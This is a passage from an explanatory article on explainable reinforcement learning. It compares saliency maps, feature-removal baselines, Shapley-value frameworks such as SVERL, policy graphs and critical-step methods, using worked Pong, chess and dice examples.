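| Piece removed | Q-values afterwards | ½ × (change in V)² | Object saliency | Δp | K | SARFA |
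|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight that protects the bishop | −2, 0, 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Uninvolved queen | −7, −9, −9 | 40.5 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pawn that restrains another move | 2, 4, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

SARFA solves the queen problem but only reduces the pawn problem. The pawn's Δp is high because a rival move's gain takes probability away from the chosen move, and K lowers the score only from 0.80 to 0.65. K can't fall below 0.59 with two equally good alternatives, or below 0.23 even with 30 of them. In a game with only two actions, K has no effect because the single alternative's share of the remaining probability is always 1.

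The pawn may deserve a score above zero. If someone asks why White played the bishop to b6 rather than b4, the pawn is the right answer, because removing it would make b4 the better move. Puri and colleagues call it irrelevant because they want to know what supports the chosen move, not what counts against the alternatives.

The scores also depend on the scale of the Q-values. Multiplying all of them by ten would not change the agent's choices but could change every Δp and K.

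Puri and colleagues gave 15 puzzles to 40 chess players rated 1600 to 2000, with or without a saliency map for the solution.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.5 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.0 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 71.0 s |
| Object saliency | 24.60% | 102.3 s |

The paper's text describes object saliency as slightly better than no map, but its figures show the reverse. In a second test, three experts rated above 2200 marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA's area under the curve was 0.92, so a randomly chosen important piece outscored a randomly chosen unimportant one 92% of the time. The area was still 0.92 after the researchers removed an unimportant piece from each position.

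Both tests measure agreement with human chess knowledge. A map that marks the pieces in the solution is a useful hint, whether or not those pieces affected the program's choice. The program was mostly Stockfish, a conventional engine that searches through moves, and on puzzles with a single correct move its choice probably depends on much the same things as a strong player's. A faithful map would score badly on these tests if the agent relied on a shortcut, such as the enemy paddle.

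### What should replace a missing feature?

A feature such as a ball's height can't simply be deleted, because the ball always has some height. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) sorted 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, which output they explain and how they summarise each feature's influence. Some methods insert zeros or default values, some blur the input, and others average the output over many possible values. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out that every baseline, the input used to represent missing features, assumes something about what it means for a feature to be missing.

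For the invented Pong policy, the assumption can reverse the result. P(down) is 0.974 before any removal.

| Replacement height | P(down), ball replaced | P(down), enemy paddle replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Level with the agent's paddle (40) | 0.962 | 0.599 |
| Top of the screen (0) | 0.920 | 0.001 |
| Middle of the screen (105) | 0.989 | above 0.999 |
| Level with the other object (58 for the ball, 60 for the enemy paddle) | 0.973 | 0.982 |

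Zero means the top of the screen here, which is a strong reason to go up, so it isn't a neutral baseline. Replacing the enemy paddle's height with the middle of the screen makes going down more likely, so its actual height appears to count against going down. This is true in the sense that an enemy paddle at 58 is a weaker reason to go down than one at 105.

The last row replaces each object with a guess based on the other. Covert and colleagues argue for refining this by averaging over the values that are likely given the remaining features, because only that is consistent with the rules of probability. But the enemy follows the ball, so either height nearly determines the other, and both objects then seem unimportant. The calculation measures how much information is lost when one height is hidden. Finding out which height the policy uses requires changing one without the other, even if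 this creates a rare state.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" The height of the agent's own paddle is a sensible baseline for explaining why the agent went down rather than stayed undecided. But this baseline can't score the paddle itself, which has the largest gradient of the three objects, −0.005. Saulières likewise reports advice, drawn from a comparison of perturbation methods, to decide first which kind of change suits the task.

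Some replacements produce states that can't occur. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a network's output may then change only because the altered input is unlike anything it was trained on. A trained network's response to a Pong screen without a paddle could be almost arbitrary, though the invented policy avoids this problem because its formula applies to any heights. In chess, Puri and colleagues never remove a king, because the position would be illegal. Their formula also gives no score for the bishop that moves to b6, because the move is impossible without that bishop. SARFA only removes pieces, so it can't show that a square mattered because it was empty.

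### Features that matter only together

Removing one feature at a time can miss a feature that has a substitute. Suppose a different Pong agent goes down whenever the ball or the enemy paddle is below its own paddle. In the usual state, both are below. If the investigator moves only the ball level with the agent's paddle, the agent still goes down because the enemy paddle is below. If the investigator moves only the enemy paddle level, the agent still goes down because the ball is below. Both objects therefore get an importance score of zero, although together they are the whole reason for the move.

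Gradients fail in the same way. Shrikumar and colleagues describe an output equal to the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, changing either one slightly or setting it to 0 doesn't affect the output.

If the agent moves down only when both objects are below its paddle, moving either one level with the paddle prevents the move, so each gets full credit and the credits add up to twice the effect. Integrated gradients avoid this double counting but can divide the credit oddly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is 0 for both, their method gives all the credit to the input with value 1. Shapley values, which average over the orders in which the inputs could be added, give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat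 subjective.

### Following saliency through training

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2026) tracked how much agents relied on each object throughout training, whereas most saliency studies examine a few frames from a finished agent. They call this reliance attention, but they computed it with a saliency method, layer-wise relevance propagation. The method works backwards from the output, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs according to their contributions. They then summed the relevance of each object's pixels and averaged over 50 fixed images.

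In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN ended with about 60% of the relevance on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. When Beylier and colleagues checked this by recolouring the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and a wall hurt none of the agents. Training DQN with a smaller store of past experience reduced both the relevance of the bricks and the damage from recolouring them.

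The researchers also built a Pong game with two balls and varied the reward. When agents could reach only one ball, they mostly went for the one with more relevance, and swapping the balls' colours in training didn't change the pattern. This supports the reading, but the agents could still be using a familiar shortcut. The opponent is programmed to stay level with the first ball, so an agent that followed the opponent might also appear to prefer that ball.

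The third check is less direct. Agents controlling a simulated arm that had to press buttons in fixed positions seemed to rely more on sensing the arm's joints than on vision. New agents trained with moving buttons gave the buttons more relevance, which fits the idea that the first agents had memorised the positions. Moving the buttons for the original agents would have tested this idea more directly.

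Beylier and colleagues repeated the main Atari and Pong analyses with gradients, averaged gradients and blurring. The broad patterns held, but the amounts of relevance differed. In the custom Pong games, these three methods assigned more than 60% of the relevance to the background. Doubling the size of the ball also raised its relevance before the agent had learned anything. It is therefore safer to compare agents on the same images than to say that one agent gives 60% of its attention to the bricks. When one network computes both the policy and the value estimate, the relevance scores also mix the two.

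### Saliency over aircraft features

When an agent's inputs are named features, there is no need to group pixels into objects. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) trains an agent to steer an aircraft around a circular no-fly zone by turning 5 degrees left or right or keeping its heading. The agent has six inputs: the aircraft's two coordinates, its distance to the target, its heading, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. The saliency of each input is the gradient of the highest Q-value with respect to that input, and bar charts show how it changes during the flight.

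The zone's coordinates had the highest saliency in steps 150 to 200, as the aircraft passed the zone, and the distance to the target had the highest saliency afterwards. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as a shift from safety to reaching the goal. This is plausible, but they ran no experiment to check it.

There are good reasons to doubt that the gradient of the highest Q-value shows how important a feature is. The zone's centre is always at (20, 20) in this environment, so the gradient for these two inputs describes a change that never occurred in training and that the network never had to learn to interpret. It is also usually impossible to change the aircraft's coordinates while holding its distance to the target fixed, because the distance depends on the coordinates. Using the highest Q-value has the same weakness as object saliency, because an input that raises the values of all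 three actions equally scores highly but has no effect on the choice.

A simple check would be to shift the zone's coordinates in the input by a few miles and see whether the agent steers around the new position. An agent that had only memorised a curved route would probably not do so.

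## What do Shapley values explain, and what can they hide?

Changing one feature at a time can miss features that substitute for each other, as it did for the agent that goes down whenever the ball or the enemy paddle is below its own paddle. Shapley values avoid this by testing each feature in every combination with the others and averaging the results. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants.

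### Dividing the credit

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates Shapley values with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a motion needs a simple majority. Suppose the parties declare their support one after another. No party has a majority alone, but any two do together, so the second party to join always decides the vote. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so all three have a Shapley value of 1/3 despite their different sizes.

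In an explanation, the features take the place of the parties. A characteristic function v(C) gives the output when only the features in the set C are available. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [|C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C with i) − v(C)]

where the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i, and |C| is the number of features in C. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins the set. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in C come before i.

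Shapley proved that this is the only division that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none.
- **Linearity:** if a game is a weighted sum of two others, its values are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Symmetry:** two features that make the same difference to every set get the same value.
- **Nullity:** a feature that never makes a difference gets zero.

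Beechey and colleagues write that the nullity axiom follows from the other three, but this is a mistake. Splitting the total equally among all features satisfies those three and still gives a share to a feature that has no effect.

In the usual state for the invented Pong policy, the agent's paddle is at 40, the ball is at 60 and the enemy paddle is at 58. The agent's paddle stays at 40, and any object treated as absent is placed level with it.

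| Objects present | P(down) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.500 |
| Ball | 0.599 |
| Enemy paddle | 0.962 |
| Both | 0.974 |

The ball raises P(down) by 0.099 when it comes first but only 0.012 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.055. The enemy paddle adds 0.462 when it comes first and 0.376 when it comes second, for an average of 0.419. The two values sum to the full rise of 0.474. The shortcut is visible in the enemy paddle's 88% share of that rise.

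Shapley values also give a sensible result for the agent that goes down if either object is below its paddle, assigning each object 1/2 instead of zero. But they assign the same values for an agent that goes down only if both objects are below, so they don't show whether one object would have been enough. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes a supplement, called Shapley residuals, that can reveal such interactions.

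### Actions, results and predictions

Researchers had applied SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, to the policies and value functions of agents that steered vehicles or managed power grids. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argued that this work had not established what the resulting numbers meant. Their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), now distinguishes three things one might explain about an agent in a state s. Each has its own characteristic function:

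- **Behaviour** is the probability of an action. Here v(C) is the average probability of that action over all states that match s on the features in C.
- **Outcome** is the expected return. Here v(C) is the return the agent would get if it had only the features in C whenever it was in s, and followed its normal policy everywhere else. In s, it would choose actions with the average probabilities just described.
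- **Prediction** is somebody's estimate of the return, such as the agent's own value function. Here v(C) is the average estimate over all states that match s on the features in C.

The averages weight each state by how often the agent visits it.

A small grid shows why the last two differ. The agent's best move is north from every square, each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal adds 10. The expected return is 8 from the two squares in the lower row and 9 from the two in the upper row, so the average estimate is 8.5. For a square in the lower row, learning the row lowers the estimate to 8, whether or not the column is known. The row's Shapley value for the prediction is therefore −0.5. But the agent would go north even if it couldn't observe the row, so the row's Shapley value for the outcome is 0.

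Shapley values of a value function can also miss features that matter, as they do in noughts and crosses. Against a perfect opponent, a perfect agent always draws, so its value function is 0 in every state and all nine squares get a Shapley value of 0. But in one of these states, the opponent is about to complete a line, and the agent will lose unless it blocks. SVERL's outcome values are highest for the two squares with the opponent's marks, because the agent might not block if it couldn't see them. Shapley values of a value function explain an estimate, and they can be badly wrong about what helps the agent play well.

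A feature can also influence an agent's behaviour without affecting the outcome. Beechey and colleagues imagine a self-driving car at a junction where both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. The road sign determines which way the car turns but contributes nothing to the outcome.

The framework is also useful in less obvious cases. In a version of Minesweeper with 16 squares and two mines, many of the visible clues help locate the first mine, but only one shows where the second is. That clue had the highest Shapley value for both behaviour and outcome.

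### Two dice and a taxi

The 2025 paper includes a dice game small enough to follow by hand. The agent has two dice and can re-roll either, both or neither. After each step the game ends with probability 0.5, and the agent earns 1 if the dice then total at least 10.

Suppose the dice show 3 and 6. The agent keeps the 6 and re-rolls the 3. A roll of 4, 5 or 6 gives a winning total, which the agent can keep until the game ends. Any other roll leaves it as well off as before. The expected return V therefore satisfies

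V = ½ × ½ + ½ × (½ × 1 + ½ × V)

which gives V = 0.67. The average estimate is 0.66 if neither die is known, 0.45 if only the 3 is known, and 0.90 if only the 6 is known. The prediction values are then

value of the 3 = ½ × [(0.45 − 0.66) + (0.67 − 0.90)] = −0.22

value of the 6 = ½ × [(0.90 − 0.66) + (0.67 − 0.45)] = 0.23

The state is about average overall, but the two Shapley values show that one die is bad and the other is good. In every state of this game, a die's Shapley value is negative exactly when the best policy re-rolls it.

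Interpreting Shapley values is harder than computing them, as a taxi example shows. The agent drives around a grid to collect a passenger and receives a penalty for trying to do so in the wrong place. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues reported that the taxi's y coordinate contributed more to the outcome than its x coordinate. They gave a convincing reason: an agent that knew only x might try to pick up the passenger from the wrong square. Two years later, they disclosed that they had accidentally swapped the two contributions, and that x contributed more. They blame their mistaken explanation on looking at only some of the combinations in the average.

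### How the Pong shortcut disappears

The first Pong calculation moved an absent object level with the agent's paddle, regardless of what the other object was doing. Researchers call this an interventional treatment of absent features. SVERL uses a conditional treatment, which infers absent features from the ones that remain.

Suppose the enemy paddle always tracks the ball, so that either height reveals the other, and that the agent goes down half the time when neither is known. If we know only that the ball is at 60, the enemy paddle must be at 58, and P(down) is 0.974. It is the same if we know only the enemy paddle's height. Whichever object comes first gets the whole rise of 0.474 and the other gets nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of 0.237.

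The enemy paddle's share has fallen from 88% to 50%, and nothing in the result suggests a shortcut. Each object would get a value of 0.241 if the policy put all its weight on the ball, and 0.237 if it put all its weight on the enemy paddle. The conditional values therefore hardly distinguish an agent that uses the ball from one that ignores it.

The road-sign example has the same problem. Each sign shows a direction and a distance, and the car follows the direction and ignores the distance. The car passes only two signs, one pointing right with 10 miles to go and one pointing left with 2 miles to go, so the distance reveals the direction. The conditional treatment therefore gives each feature a credit of 0.25 for the right turn. If Beechey and colleagues instead assume that the car would turn at random without the direction, the direction gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0.

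This doesn't break the nullity axiom, even though the distance never affects the car's decision, because the axiom is about the characteristic function, not the policy, and knowing the distance changes v(C). Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, therefore object to using Shapley's uniqueness proof to justify an explanation. The proof establishes a unique division for each characteristic function, but researchers can choose among several characteristic functions for the same model. They tested this on a model that predicted diabetes progression using only three of ten features. The conditional treatment gave credit to the seven unused features, whereas the baseline treatment gave them none.

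### Which treatment suits which question?

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), interventional values show how forcing a feature to its baseline value would change the output, while conditional values show how observing the feature changes the expected output. A spectator predicting the Pong agent's next move against the usual enemy can watch either object, so it is fair for conditional values to give both equal credit. A developer who is about to change the enemy needs the interventional values.

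*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends the interventional treatment by distinguishing real-world features from the numbers that go into the program. The ball may well cause the enemy paddle to move in the game, but an investigator can still feed the policy any pair of heights. On this view, an explanation should show how those numbers cause the output. The paper proposes drawing the missing inputs from their overall distribution, ignoring the values of the known ones. In its simplest example, the output equals the first of two features that always have the same value. The conditional treatment gives half the credit to the second feature, which the formula doesn't use.

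The main objection to interventions is that they can produce impossible inputs. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional treatment partly because they think a policy's response to an undefined state can't be interpreted. Impossible inputs are a serious problem in noughts and crosses, where mixing squares from different games can produce boards that break the rules. The problem is less serious in Pong, where an enemy paddle far from the ball is unusual but possible.

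They also argue that neural networks tend to use every feature at least a little, so guaranteeing that unused features get zero attribution matters mainly in contrived examples. That doesn't resolve the problem in the Pong case, because the policy does use the ball a little, yet the conditional treatment raises the ball's share from 12% to 50%.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose, and gives an experiment for each side. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by Shapley value and reset the top ones to their average. This lowered the predicted risk much further with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one, which sometimes placed features high that the model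 hardly used.

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. The conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they also gave credit to correlated genes that the model had not used. This helps a biologist, who uses the model to learn about the disease. But someone who asks why an agent moved its paddle wants to learn about the policy itself, so the loan example is the better guide here.

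Conditional values can still be useful for auditing a model. Chen and colleagues point out that these values can give credit to a sensitive feature that a designer left out on purpose, if the model reconstructs it from correlated features. The feature's interventional value would be zero.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes keeping the intervention but limiting it to realistic combinations of features. This probably helps when correlations are moderate. But when the enemy paddle always tracks the ball, the only realistic position for the paddle when the ball is at 60 is 58, so the two objects get equal credit again.

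The conditional treatment also requires estimating how the features depend on each other, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes as a disadvantage. Sundararajan and Najmi show that a simple estimate can fail badly. If no other recorded state has exactly the same ball height or enemy height, either height alone identifies the state, so each gets half the credit whatever the policy does. In Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise made the Shapley values of all ten features identical.

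### Other choices that change the values

Even with the interventional treatment, one policy has many sets of Shapley values. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) found that the most important feature, and even the sign of its value, could depend on whether the values explained a model's probability, log odds or final decision. The Pong policy's Shapley values vary in a similar way. This table uses the original baseline, level with the agent's paddle.

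| Output | Ball | Enemy paddle |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of going down | 0.055 | 0.419 |
| Log odds of going down (z) | 0.40 | 3.24 |
| More likely action (down = 1, tie = 0.5, up = 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the shortcut disappears even though neither object is inferred from the other. Either object alone is enough to make "down" the more likely action, so the two get equal credit. Many agents always take their most likely action, and an explanation of that choice would not show the enemy paddle's much larger influence.

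Shapley values also depend on the baseline. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) reports that the standard choice is a vector of zeros. In Pong, zero is the top of the screen. With this baseline, the ball's share of P(down) drops to 0.028 and the enemy paddle's rises to 0.946.

Shapley values also depend on the designer's choice of features. When the features are gaps with a baseline of zero, their Shapley values for z are the terms of the formula. The agent therefore still appears to be watching the ball if the designer measures the enemy paddle's gap from the ball, even though the values satisfy all four axioms.

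Beechey and colleagues prove that the conditional Shapley values for behaviour and prediction average exactly zero for every feature when each state is weighted by how often the agent visits it. The values measure departures from the average output, so the positive and negative ones cancel, and these averages can't show which features matter most. Outcome values don't have to cancel, but Beechey and colleagues leave open what an average of those values would mean.

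### The cost of an exact answer

A game with n features has 2^n subsets of features, and the conditional treatment needs an average over the states for each subset. The 12 numbers in the Pong object list have 4,096 subsets, and 36 features have about 69 billion.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) presents FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate Shapley values. For explanations of behaviour, the first network receives a state with some features hidden and learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. It receives the same input for states that differ only in the hidden features, so its error is smallest when it predicts the average of their action probabilities, which is v(C).

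A second network learns to output the Shapley values themselves. Its training minimises

average of [v(C) − v(no features) − Σ φ_i]²

where the sum covers the features in C. The program samples sets of k features with a weight proportional to (n − 1) / [(number of sets of size k) × k × (n − k)]. With these weights, the best fit that also satisfies efficiency is exactly the Shapley values. The program then adjusts all the estimates by the same amount so that they add up correctly. Outcomes need a further network, which estimates the agent's return for each combination of state and hidden features.

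Beechey and Şimşek tested the method on Mastermind, a code-breaking game. In a version with 8 features and 53 states, where they could compute the exact answers, the mean squared error for outcomes fell below 0.01 at every stage. That bound allows a typical error of up to about 0.1, which in the Pong probabilities would be larger than the ball's entire value of 0.055.

Errors in the first network also carried over to the second. When explaining behaviour, Beechey and Şimşek could avoid this by dropping the first network and replacing v(C) with the action probability from one randomly chosen matching state. Individual samples are noisy, but the noise averages out over training. This method halved total training time and was as accurate as using exact values of v(C).

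The largest version of the game had 36 features and at least 280 billion states. To explain behaviour, the first network needed about 1.2 million training updates and the second 0.7 million, roughly the same as with 24 features. Nobody can compute the exact values at this size, and Beechey and Şimşek caution that a low training error doesn't establish accuracy, since the second network may have learned to explain the first one's mistakes. They show one explanation from this game, in which the most recent guesses matter most, and note that it fits a sensible strategy, which makes it plausible but not necessarily faithful. FastSVERL approximates the conditional values, so even with no approximation error it would give the Pong ball and the enemy paddle equal credit.

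## When does the agent take an action, and which moments matter?

A Shapley value applies to a single state, so it can't show the conditions under which an agent generally takes an action, or which moments decided the result of a game. People ask about both with the word "when", as in "When do you move down?" and "When did you lose the point?"

### A rule made from counts

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that lets robots answer questions about their own behaviour. They demonstrated it on controllers with hand-written logic and on controllers trained by reinforcement learning, including deep networks. The method needs only a record of states and actions. It describes each state with a fixed list of predicates, puts states with the same true and false predicates into one group, and counts what happens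 in each group:

P(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s)

P(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

Here N(s) is the number of visits to group s, N(s, a) is how often the agent took action a there, and N(s, a, s′) is how often this led to group s′. The groups and the transitions between them form a policy graph.

Suppose an observer records 1,000 states from the invented Pong policy and uses two predicates, "the ball is below the agent's paddle" and "the ball is approaching the agent". The enemy paddle stays close to the ball except when the agent has just hit the ball downwards. The enemy then has to chase the ball, and its paddle stays above the agent's for a while. To keep the arithmetic simple, all states in a row have the same heights.

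| Ball below? | Approaching? | Own, ball, enemy heights | States | Moves down | Estimated P(down) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40, 60, 58 | 250 | 244 | 0.98 |
| Yes | No | 40, 60, 30 | 200 | 40 | 0.20 |
| No | Yes | 60, 40, 42 | 250 | 6 | 0.02 |
| No | No | 60, 40, 42 | 300 | 8 | 0.03 |

Down is the more common action in only one row, which gives the rule "I move down when the ball is below me and approaching". Up is more common in the other three. Listing all three would be clumsy, so a program uses Boolean simplification to merge rows that differ in only one predicate, which gives "I move up when the ball is above me or moving away".

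These rules describe ordinary play well, predicting 940 of the 1,000 moves. But the policy has no input for the ball's direction, so "approaching" can't be part of the cause. If the ball reverses direction while the heights stay at 40, 60 and 58, the rules predict up, but P(down) is still 0.974. If the ball is below and approaching but the enemy paddle is at 30, the rules predict down, but P(down) is only 0.20.

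This mistake was unavoidable because the vocabulary didn't include the enemy paddle. With a third predicate, "the enemy paddle is below the agent's", the rule could be "I move down when the enemy paddle is below me". This is much closer to the formula, but it also predicts exactly 940 moves. Three predicates allow eight combinations, but only four occur in the record, and the two rules agree on all four. A simplification program that can assign either action to the missing combinations would pick the enemy rule because it is shorter. It would do so only by luck, because a rule's length depends on which ideas happen to have their own predicate.

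### Adding the agent's aims

A typical answer from Hayes and Shah's system is that the robot goes north if it is carrying the part and the delivery area is to the north. This describes the circumstances of the action but not its purpose. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) argue that people usually explain deliberate actions by their purpose, as in "I boil water because I want to make spaghetti". They therefore add possible aims, called desires, to the policy graph.

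A desire consists of a set of states and an action that would fulfil it there. They tested the idea in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. To fulfil the desire to deliver soup, for example, an agent must hold soup, face the serving counter and choose "interact". The agent's intention to fulfil desire d from state s is then

I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(fulfilling action | last state of the path)

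where the sum covers all paths from s to a state in which the agent can fulfil the desire, leaving out paths that fulfil it on the way. If there is only one path, the agent completes it with probability 0.8 and then serves the soup with probability 0.9, the intention is 0.72. The program attributes the intention to the agent if this number reaches a commitment threshold, which the researchers often set at 0.5. To explain an action, it calculates how much the action is expected to raise the intention:

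expected increase = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × I_d(s′) − I_d(s)

Interpretability is the share of the time that the program can attribute an intention to the agent, and reliability is the average probability that the agent will then fulfil it. A higher threshold makes the explanations more reliable but leaves more behaviour unexplained. In one kitchen, the program could attribute an intention to an agent 77% of the time, with a reliability of 91%. In another, it could do so only about 15% of the time for agents that specialised in delivering soup.

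The 91% is calculated from the graph's probabilities, not from a separate count of how often the agent delivered the soup, so any error from grouping different states together affects it too. The word "intention" also suggests more than the formula measures. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found that even an agent choosing actions at random had high reliability in a few states, because random moves there usually fulfilled a desire. The interpretability metric revealed the problem, because the agent spent less than 0.1% of its time in such states.

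### How to tell a bad vocabulary from a good one

A detailed vocabulary creates many groups, each with few observations, while a coarse one mixes states in which the agent behaves differently. One way to compare vocabularies is by entropy, which measures how uncertain the next action is when only the group is known:

H(s) = −Σ P(a | s) × log₂ P(a | s)

In the Pong table, the entropy is about 0.16 bits when the ball is below and approaching, and 0.72 bits when it is below and moving away. The higher entropy is a sign that something outside the vocabulary may be affecting the action.

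Low entropy doesn't guarantee a useful vocabulary. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues imagine an agent at a traffic light that earns a reward for going up on green and a penalty for going up on red. It always goes up on green and left on yellow, and on red it picks at random among left, down and right. A vocabulary with only "green" and "not green" captures the decision that earns the reward, while one with only "red" and "not red" misses it by grouping green with yellow. If the light is yellow 50% of the time, red 45% and green 5%, the average entropy is 1.15 bits for the useful vocabulary but only 0.95 for the other, because the harmless random choices on red affect the average more than the rare decision on green. (The paper gives 0.89 and 0.71, which don't match these frequencies but are in the same order.)

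*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 830 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each. It described the car's situation with eleven predicates, such as the car's speed, its position in the lane and whether a pedestrian was ahead. The program attributed some intention to the car 75.7% of the time, with a reliability of 92.0%. The intention was mostly to keep in lane.

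The cases that looked wrong were more informative. At night, the program never attributed an intention to stop at a stop sign or to ignore one. Montese and colleagues suggest that the vision system may have missed the signs, people may have labelled them badly, or the night drives may have covered areas without stop signs. In another scene, the intention to change lanes appeared later than the manoeuvre because the map lacked part of a lane divider.

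Later in that scene, another vehicle cut in and the car braked. When asked why, the program answered that braking served a lane change to the left, with a 0.200 probability of raising that intention by 0.008. The obvious reason, avoiding a collision, wasn't on the list of desires. The Pong rule had a similar gap, but it left out an object, the enemy paddle, rather than an aim. Readers can at least tell from the tiny increase that the braking answer is a poor one, whereas the Pong rule gives them no such sign.

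### Why, why not and when

Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, present PolicyExplainer, a visual tool that lets people question an agent. It first fits a decision tree, a branching series of threshold tests on the features, to a list of states and the policy's action in each. The tree then provides three kinds of answer:

- **Why this action?** The tool shows the tests that the current state passes on its way through the tree.
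- **Why not another action?** It finds the nearest state in which the policy takes the other action and shows the tests for both states.
- **When does the agent take this action?** It finds the three branches that lead to the action in the most states and shows their tests.

The why-not answer can reveal a shortcut that a rule about ordinary play would hide. In the usual Pong state, the agent's paddle is at height 40, the ball at 60 and the enemy paddle at 58. In the nearest state where up is as likely as down, they are at 50, 59 and 49. The ball has barely moved and is still 9 units below the agent's paddle, but the enemy paddle is now slightly above the agent's. Comparing the two states gives a person good reason to suspect that the agent relies on the enemy paddle. But the tool can only find such a state if it is on the list, and recorded games may rarely include states where the ball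 and enemy paddle are 10 units apart. Which state is nearest also depends on the units, since the tool measures straight-line distance between lists of feature values.

In one example, a robot must bring two boxes to a goal. It can carry both at once but always delivers them one at a time. If a user asks when the robot picks up a box, the tool shows that the robot does so only when it is carrying nothing. This makes the odd behaviour clear but doesn't explain why the robot learned it.

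Mishra and colleagues report that their trees matched the policies in at least 99% of states. They deliberately overfitted the trees, which is reasonable when the list of states includes every possible one. But for an agent that recommends HIV drugs, the features vary continuously and the list held only 568 selected states, so the figure doesn't cover the many patients whose feature values fall between those states.

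They also compared the tool with Hayes and Shah's text explanations in a study of ten computer science students. All ten preferred the visual explanations, and several gave up on the text because it was too long. But the participants decided for themselves when they had understood an explanation, and nobody checked whether they were right.

### Rules for mobile networks

*SYMBXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that manage mobile networks. Its predicates combine a change with a level. For example, inc(users, Q4) means the number of users has risen and is now in the top quarter of the values seen so far. The program counts how often each symbolic state and action occurs and draws a graph of how one action follows another. For an agent that divides radio capacity among three types of traffic, the graph has at most 180 nodes, compared with 31,752 in an earlier method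 that used the raw numbers.

The compact description helped expose a design problem. The developers had trained one version of this agent to favour high-speed traffic and another to favour traffic that needs short delays, but the second version was only slightly better at keeping delays down. Duttagupta and colleagues concluded that changing the reward weights was not enough to produce the intended behaviour.

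They also used the symbols to improve an agent that chooses which users to serve. When the agent picks an action, their program searches the agent's past for similar symbolic states and substitutes an earlier action if it earned a higher reward. This raised the median total reward by about 12%, which is good evidence that the symbols group situations in which similar actions work well. Because the improvement comes from overriding the agent's choices, it isn't evidence that the symbols describe the agent's reasons. A symbol's meaning can also change, since the program updates the boundaries between quarters as new data arrive.

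### Which steps decided the result?

A rule about when the agent moves down treats every move down alike, including those that made no difference to the score. PolicyExplainer has a simple measure of how much a choice matters:

criticality of s = max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a)

The criticality of a state s is the estimated loss from taking one random action in s and then playing normally. If three actions have Q-values of 2, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.67 and the criticality is 2 − 0.67 = 1.33. The measure's accuracy depends on the agent's estimates, and it covers only one step at a time. In Pong, one random move while the ball is far away does almost no harm, but thirty in a row could lose the point.

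Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, instead test many steps together. They train a second network, the mask, which observes the state at each step and outputs 0 or 1. If the output is 0, the agent acts as usual. If it is 1, a random action replaces the agent's choice. The mask learns to minimise

|η(π) − η(π̄)|

where η is the expected total reward, π is the agent's policy and π̄ is the same policy with some of its actions replaced. The steps that the mask leaves alone are the critical ones. HEX-RL picks out important steps in text adventures partly by which steps occur together, but StateMask changes the actions and uses the rewards that follow.

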